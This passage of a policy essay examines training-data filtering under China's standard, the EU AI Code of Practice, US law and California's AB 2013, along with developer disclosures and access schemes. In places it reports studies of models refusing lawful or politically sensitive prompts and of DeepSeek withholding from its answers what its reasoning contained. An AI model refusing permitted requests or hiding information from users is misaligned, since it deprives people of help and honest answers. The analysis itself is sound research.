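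Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but the filing procedure gives it more force than that suggests. Its 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, required companies to assess themselves against its requirements when they filed and to submit the results. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation of the current standard, thinks it is unclear how far the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

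The list of 31 risks does not name weapons knowledge, though some of it could fall under national security or terrorism. A separate government document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers it directly. China Daily quotes a warning in the second version, from September 2025, that extremists could exploit what models learn about weapons from broad training data. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework calls for developers to "ensure exclusion of sensitive [training] data" on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. A third version, released in September 2026, extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models, as Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.

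Enforcement has intensified this year, largely because of rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes a national campaign that removed 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against more than 49,000 accounts. The internet regulator also reported that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened their review of training data. The penalties it publicised were for impersonation, sexual material and content harmful to children, not for what a model had learned.

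### What Chinese models leave out

Researchers have found clear signs of political control in Chinese models, but mostly in their answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek's chatbot on 646 politically sensitive topics. The chatbot blocked only 12 outright. Far more often, its written reasoning included information that its final answer omitted. This gap was largest when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilise people.

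The model could still produce the information, so training filters had not removed it. The standard's thresholds help explain why, since a corpus of 100 million documents could pass the 98% check and still contain two million prohibited ones, from which a model could learn a good deal. Chinese developers therefore probably depend more on controlling answers than on keeping knowledge out of their models.

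*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country involved. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. Refusals depended most on whether a request could help people act together. The models even refused requests about peaceful demonstrations in support of the government. They also refused some criticism that had little to do with organising people, although they could distinguish it from requests that did.

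In *"That Violates My Policies"*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically refused them. The group, from a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, also ranked AI laws in six jurisdictions by how well they protect expression. The United States came first, just ahead of the EU at 91.3%, and China came last at 12%.

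### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers specific to such models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

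That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to use "appropriate" safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The first of its eight examples is "filtering and cleaning training data", and others include refusals, output filters and restricting access to vetted users. Its example of data to filter is data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The chapter doesn't name virology or any other subject that developers should leave out.

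A signatory could therefore comply without filtering any science out of its training data, if its other safeguards were strong enough. An open-weight developer has fewer options, and its data filtering would have to withstand further training, which the filtering of ESM-2 did not.

Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act, but may show by other means that they do. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Act lets the Commission require the company to reduce that risk. If the Commission told a company to filter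 out particular papers, the omission would no longer be voluntary, and the company could challenge the instruction in the EU's courts.

European law requires companies to remove some data to protect individuals. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can in certain circumstances require a company to erase data about them, even if the data are true and already public. There are exceptions for free expression and for some scientific research. China's standard similarly requires a person's consent before a developer trains on their personal information. These duties protect privacy and do not justify removing a virology paper, although a developer might use the same unlearning method to remove personal data and scientific knowledge.

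### The two systems compared

| | China's standard | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | political and social control, along with privacy, copyright and equal treatment | preventing severe harm from the most capable models |
| Companies covered | providers of generative AI services to the public | signatories that make the most capable models |
| Content to leave out | 29 categories, some of them political | none specified |
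| Precision | exact thresholds, vague categories | a general duty with examples |
| Review | companies assess themselves and file with the government | the EU's AI Office, with some independent testing |
| Disclosure | general information for users | detailed report to the AI Office, public summary where needed |

If the three-part test bound China, the political categories in China's standard would fail it. "Harming the national image" is too vague for a developer to know which history books to exclude, and protecting that image isn't a legitimate aim under the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee rules out banning online material just because it criticises the government. The 5% rule is disproportionate because it discards lawful pages along with prohibited ones. Prohibiting some other categories, such as incitement to terrorism or violations of privacy, does serve legitimate aims.

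The EU code does better on aim and necessity. Preventing a biological attack is a legitimate aim, and letting companies choose among safeguards makes it easier to avoid the most restrictive one. The code does worse on precision, because the word "appropriate" gives companies little guidance. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues are also concerned about the definition of systemic risk. A company that fears a large fine may filter more than it needs to, because a regulator is more likely to notice a dangerous answer than a missing fact.

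Neither system requires companies to tell the public what a filter removed. Signatories of the EU code must report to the AI Office on their safeguards and the safeguards' limitations. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive details. The AI Act separately requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but that summary describes the data used, so the liver specialist couldn't learn from it that a filter had removed her paper.

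### Turning a safety filter into a political one

Critics of safety filtering warn that governments could use the same tools for political censorship. This would be technically easy, because a classifier learns whatever categories people label for it. A developer could replace the virology examples with reports of a protest and run the same program. The sampling checks and official filings would work just as well for censorship.

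China's rules show how closely safety restrictions and censorship can be linked. One of the companion standards covers pretraining data. In its translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET notes that "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

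China is a poor example of drift from safety to censorship, because the censorship came first. The 2023 rules already contained the political duties, and the government asked for weapons data to be excluded only in later guidance. This shows that one system can serve both purposes, but not that a democracy that begins by filtering weapons research will end up filtering politics.

Restrictions can also drift beyond their purpose without any official intending it. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1 both refused politically sensitive prompts that showed hardly any malicious intent. A filter aimed at dangerous virology could similarly remove reports of accidents at virus laboratories.

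Defenders of filtering reply that a narrow scope and outside review can prevent governments from expanding it to subjects such as protests. If the scope is a list of weapons, a government would have to change the list to add protests, which would make the expansion visible. The people who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter requires all signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

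Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond those four, and the chapter's examples include threats to democratic processes and "radicalising, or false content". A cautious company could use these as grounds for filtering lawful political writing. But the list also includes risks to freedom of expression and information, so a company might have to count excessive filtering as a risk too.

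Outside review works better for refusals than for training filters. The EU chapter gives independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, which they can compare with the public version to see what the refusals hide. If the developer filtered the data before pretraining, every version lacks the same knowledge, so the comparison can't show what was removed. The DeepSeek auditors could similarly identify information missing from the model's answers because it still appeared in the model's reasoning. If a filter had kept DeepSeek from learning about a protest, the auditors might have mistaken the gap for ordinary ignorance.

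To detect political filtering, reviewers would need to see the filter's categories and a random sample of the documents it removed. The AI Office can ask EU signatories for a detailed description of their safeguards. That may be enough to catch a company that filters too much on its own initiative, but not one that does so under government pressure. In that case, someone independent of both the company and the government would have to see the sample, which the code doesn't require.

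## When developers choose what to leave out

Neither American nor European law names any branch of science that developers must leave out of training data, so companies make most of these decisions themselves. The free-speech guarantees in the First Amendment and human-rights treaties bind governments, so they seldom apply to companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a private non-profit running New York's public-access television channels did not have to obey the First Amendment. The next year, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that YouTube's wide use had made it a public forum.

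A liver specialist who gets a poor answer about hepatitis B from an AI model has no free-speech claim against the model's developer. The developer may itself have a free-speech right to choose its data. She might have a claim under consumer law if the company had advertised the model as having complete medical knowledge, but an ordinary gap isn't false advertising. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights, including the freedom to seek information, but the principles aren't binding.

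### What developers say they remove

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the trillions of tokens of pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't explain how the filters worked, how much they removed or what difference they made.

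*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of how attackers could misuse gpt-oss, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. This is much cruder than filtering. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a finding explained in 20 documents would still appear in about ten, but a finding explained in only one would have an even chance of disappearing, whether or not it was dangerous.

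OpenAI tested the finished model by training the larger version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even then it did not reach the company's "High" level of risk. On most of the biology tests, other open models already scored close to it. These results are evidence about whether the release was safe, but OpenAI would have needed a second model trained on unfiltered data to show what the filter contributed. The larger model nearly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, in a test of realistic health conversations. The filter evidently left a lot of medical knowledge intact, though such a test may miss gaps in virology.

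Developers tend to be vaguer about closed models. For GPT-5, OpenAI described "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", and gave personal information and sexual material involving minors as examples of what it tries to keep out. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions several methods, "including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text, but classification could mean filtering out weapons research or spam. In 2025, Anthropic published its experiment on removing weapons-related text, but readers can't tell from this description whether it did anything similar for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

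The Chinese company Moonshot AI has been more open about results. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, while keeping general programming skills. Moonshot also removed security tasks from the model's reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

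The filtered version therefore failed twice as many tasks (19.0% instead of 9.5%), but it still solved about nine-tenths as many as the unfiltered version. An attacker who has to break into one particular system would notice the difference more than one who can try hundreds. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the model is still much better at such attacks than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

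The timing of the removal may partly explain the small effect. Moonshot took out the security data at two later stages of training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Staying behind closed models is a weak limit, because those models come with monitoring and blocks that someone running Kimi at home can leave out. A criminal may get more use from a slightly worse model that never refuses. The limit also rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

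None of these three developers has given a full account of its filtering:

| Model | Material removed | Method | Amount | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | harmful content, especially hazardous biology | filters from GPT-4o | some biology datasets halved, filter's share not given | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | not specified | "deduplication and classification" | not given | not given |
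| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | cyber-related data | not given | not given | 81.0% instead of 90.5% on an internal test |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies stay silent because they don't want to help competitors and because they fear copyright lawsuits over what their data contains. Neither reason has much to do with safety. A company could state how many virology papers it removed without revealing the rest of its corpus.

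The public summaries that European law requires don't show what legal material a developer left out. Recent examples are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. The European Commission's template for these summaries requires companies to explain how they kept illegal content out of their data, which doesn't cover legal material such as a published virology paper.

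### A librarian's test

Librarians have long had to explain how declining to stock a book differs from censoring it. In *Not Censorship but Selection* (1953), the American librarian Lester Asheim accepted that both can keep a book off the shelf, but argued that selectors and censors decide differently. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and considers it as a whole, so its strengths can outweigh a few objectionable pages. A censor looks for reasons to reject the book and may do so over an isolated passage.

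By this test, filtering with a word list is closer to censorship. O'Brien and colleagues' list removed about one document in twelve from the data for the main stage of training. It excluded any document containing at least two listed terms, regardless of its other content. It could have excluded a guide for transplant patients that mentioned "memory B cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

Using a classifier to recheck flagged documents can bring the process closer to selection. The one that O'Brien and colleagues used in the final stage cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged. But even a narrow classifier like this scores a document by its worst passage and measures only risk, so the usefulness of a report on how a hospital contained an outbreak would not count in its favor. A developer could also score documents for usefulness and remove a doubtful one only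 if the risk clearly outweighed its value.

Asheim's test doesn't settle whether a filter is justified. He was writing about books that people attacked as obscene or subversive, whose censors claimed to protect readers from ideas. A weapons filter is meant to protect other people from what a reader might do, and a passage like Scanlon's nerve-gas recipe can matter more than the rest of the book. A developer may have good reason to search for such passages, but it needs evidence that they are dangerous enough to justify losing everything around them.

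Library users also have a protection that users of AI models lack. They can search the catalogue, see that a book is missing and order it from another library.

### When a government makes the request

In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the government is responsible for a private decision when it has coerced that decision, or encouraged it so strongly that the law must treat the choice as the government's own.

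In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court explained that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not use threats to make companies punish or suppress it. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. To tell persuasion from threats, judges can consider how the official worded the request, what power the official had over the company, whether the company took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

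Suppose a US agency asks a developer to leave 200 virology papers out of its next model. If government scientists explain the danger and leave the decision to the company, the request is probably lawful persuasion. If an official who also decides on the company's export licences brings up a pending application, a court could well see a threat. The law on government contracts is less clear. An agency can specify what it wants in a model it buys for its own use, but its legal position would be weaker if it demanded the same filter in the version the company sells to everyone.

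Officials may still warn companies that they will enforce a valid law. If Congress passed a narrow restriction on open-weight releases and the courts upheld it, an official could remind developers of the penalties.

Proving that pressure caused an omission would be difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that they lacked standing to sue because they hadn't shown a sufficient link between their injuries and the officials' conduct. The platforms had begun moderating such posts before many of the officials contacted them, and had their own reasons for doing so. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had acted unlawfully.

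Users of AI models would find that link even harder to establish. The people who sued in *Murthy* could point to posts and accounts that platforms had restricted. The liver specialist doesn't know that her paper is missing or whether an official asked for its removal, and most developers already have their own reasons to filter. The developer would know about any request, but a company that needs government licences and contracts may prefer to comply quietly. Developers could make such pressure easier to detect by publishing every official request to remove data, after a delay if secrecy is necessary.

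Moonshot announced its cuts about a week after China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities, as AsiaOne reports. The timing alone is weak evidence of Moonshot's motives. The company may have been preparing for the new rules, following its own policy, or both.

### What California makes developers disclose

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used to train it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists the 12 topics that a summary must address, such as the sources of the data, its size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California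 AI training data law* (2026), the law applies to models released since 2022. The law exempts some systems used only for security, aircraft operations or national defence.

The ninth topic comes closest to covering omission. A developer must state whether it cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. Removing virology papers presumably counts as a modification. But a developer might satisfy the law by writing that it removed harmful content to make the model safer, and the liver specialist would learn almost nothing from that. As Popular AI notes, the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

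xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, summarises its complaint. The company argues that its choice of data is valuable because competitors don't know it, so the law destroys trade secrets and also forces the company to speak. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and so he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of strict scrutiny.

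One of Bernal's examples applies well to the liver specialist. He saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical or scientific information, so that she could judge whether the model was reliable enough for her purposes. The same reasoning would support telling her what the developer had removed.

Bernal also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because the state might have demanded more than it needed. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The state replied that the required facts are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argued in a brief that a few large companies control information the public needs (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The appeal was still undecided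 in late November.

Lawmakers who wanted to go further than AB 2013 could learn from an earlier case. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories that the state had chosen. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), who discuss the case in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. A law that required every developer to report what it had done about "dangerous biology" could be blocked for similar reasons. It would be safer to ask each company which subjects it has chosen to filter, how many documents it removed and how it tested the result.

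### Describing exclusions without publishing a target list

A complete list of removed papers could save attackers a search, like the reading list of the Nth Country physicists. The filter would be almost as revealing, because anyone who had it could run it over the published literature and see which papers scored highest. But users can learn most of what they need without either. A developer could divide the information like this:

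| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| subjects filtered, in general terms, with reasons, the number of documents removed and the effect on harmless tests | everyone |
| whether the developer removed a particular paper | its authors, on request |
| thresholds, error rates and a random sample of the removed documents | independent reviewers, in confidence |
| the full list and the filter itself | a few of the developer's staff, and a regulator able to keep them secure |

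A small random sample would reveal serious overfiltering. Suppose a filter removed 35 million documents, and reviewers judged 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen ones to be harmless. Then about 60% of the removed documents, or roughly 21 million, are probably harmless, with a margin of error of three percentage points. At a minute per document, the check would take about 17 hours, although research papers would take longer. The developer could then publish the 600 harmless documents, which would show users what they were losing without pointing anyone to a hazard.

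Letting authors ask about their own papers carries more risk. Someone who could ask about thousands of papers could reconstruct the list, so the developer would have to confirm who wrote each paper and limit the number of questions. In return, an author could explain why a paper was useful or harmless, as the bird flu researchers did when they spoke to the advisory board.

### A separate store for vetted users

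If the developer discloses what it left out, the liver specialist can learn that her paper is missing, but the model still can't use the paper's findings. The developer of a closed model could solve this by keeping sensitive papers in a separate store, as EleutherAI suggests, and having the model search it only for users the developer has checked. Other users would get an answer without the paper, ideally with a notice that some material is restricted.

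Mistakes are much easier to fix in a store than in a training corpus. If reviewers decide a paper is harmless, staff can open it to everyone the same day instead of waiting for the next model. They can also withdraw access from someone who abuses it. The store would keep a record of who asked for what, which could help catch misuse but would also expose researchers' unpublished ideas to the company.

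A store might not fully replace knowledge learned in training. In the experiment where filtered models nearly matched the unfiltered one, O'Brien and colleagues gave the models the right abstract, with no misleading or conflicting text. A real search would return several papers, some irrelevant. The specialist might need the model to notice that two studies of microRNA disagree because they tested different kinds of patient, and a model that had learned little virology could miss that.

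Hospital doctors and scientists at universities and companies would gain the most, because they can easily prove who they are. Students, patients, journalists and independent researchers might get no access. Such checks tend to favour well-known institutions, as NTI warned in its managed-access proposal. Everyone could still read the papers elsewhere, since the store would hold only public knowledge. But the people shut out would lose the model's help in understanding those papers, and they need that help more than a virologist does.

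This unfairness is hard to avoid, because novices are also the people a store is best at stopping. It is less effective against trained scientists like those in Anthropic's misuse report, some of whom might have passed an identity check. A developer could limit the unfairness by restricting very few papers and by letting a teacher or local doctor vouch for people who have no institution to do so.

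The approach is much weaker for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't control what goes into the prompt. The developer could run an online database for vetted users, but anyone else could download the same public papers, build their own database and connect it to the model without having to defeat any safeguard. A database of unpublished material, as in Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme, is harder to replace because outsiders have no copies.

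An online store would also serve some honest users of open models poorly. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. An organisation may choose such a model because it can run the model without sending its code to anyone. To use the store, it would have to identify itself and send its questions to the developer. Many organisations would probably not use the store, so they would lack the security knowledge that the developer left out of the weights.
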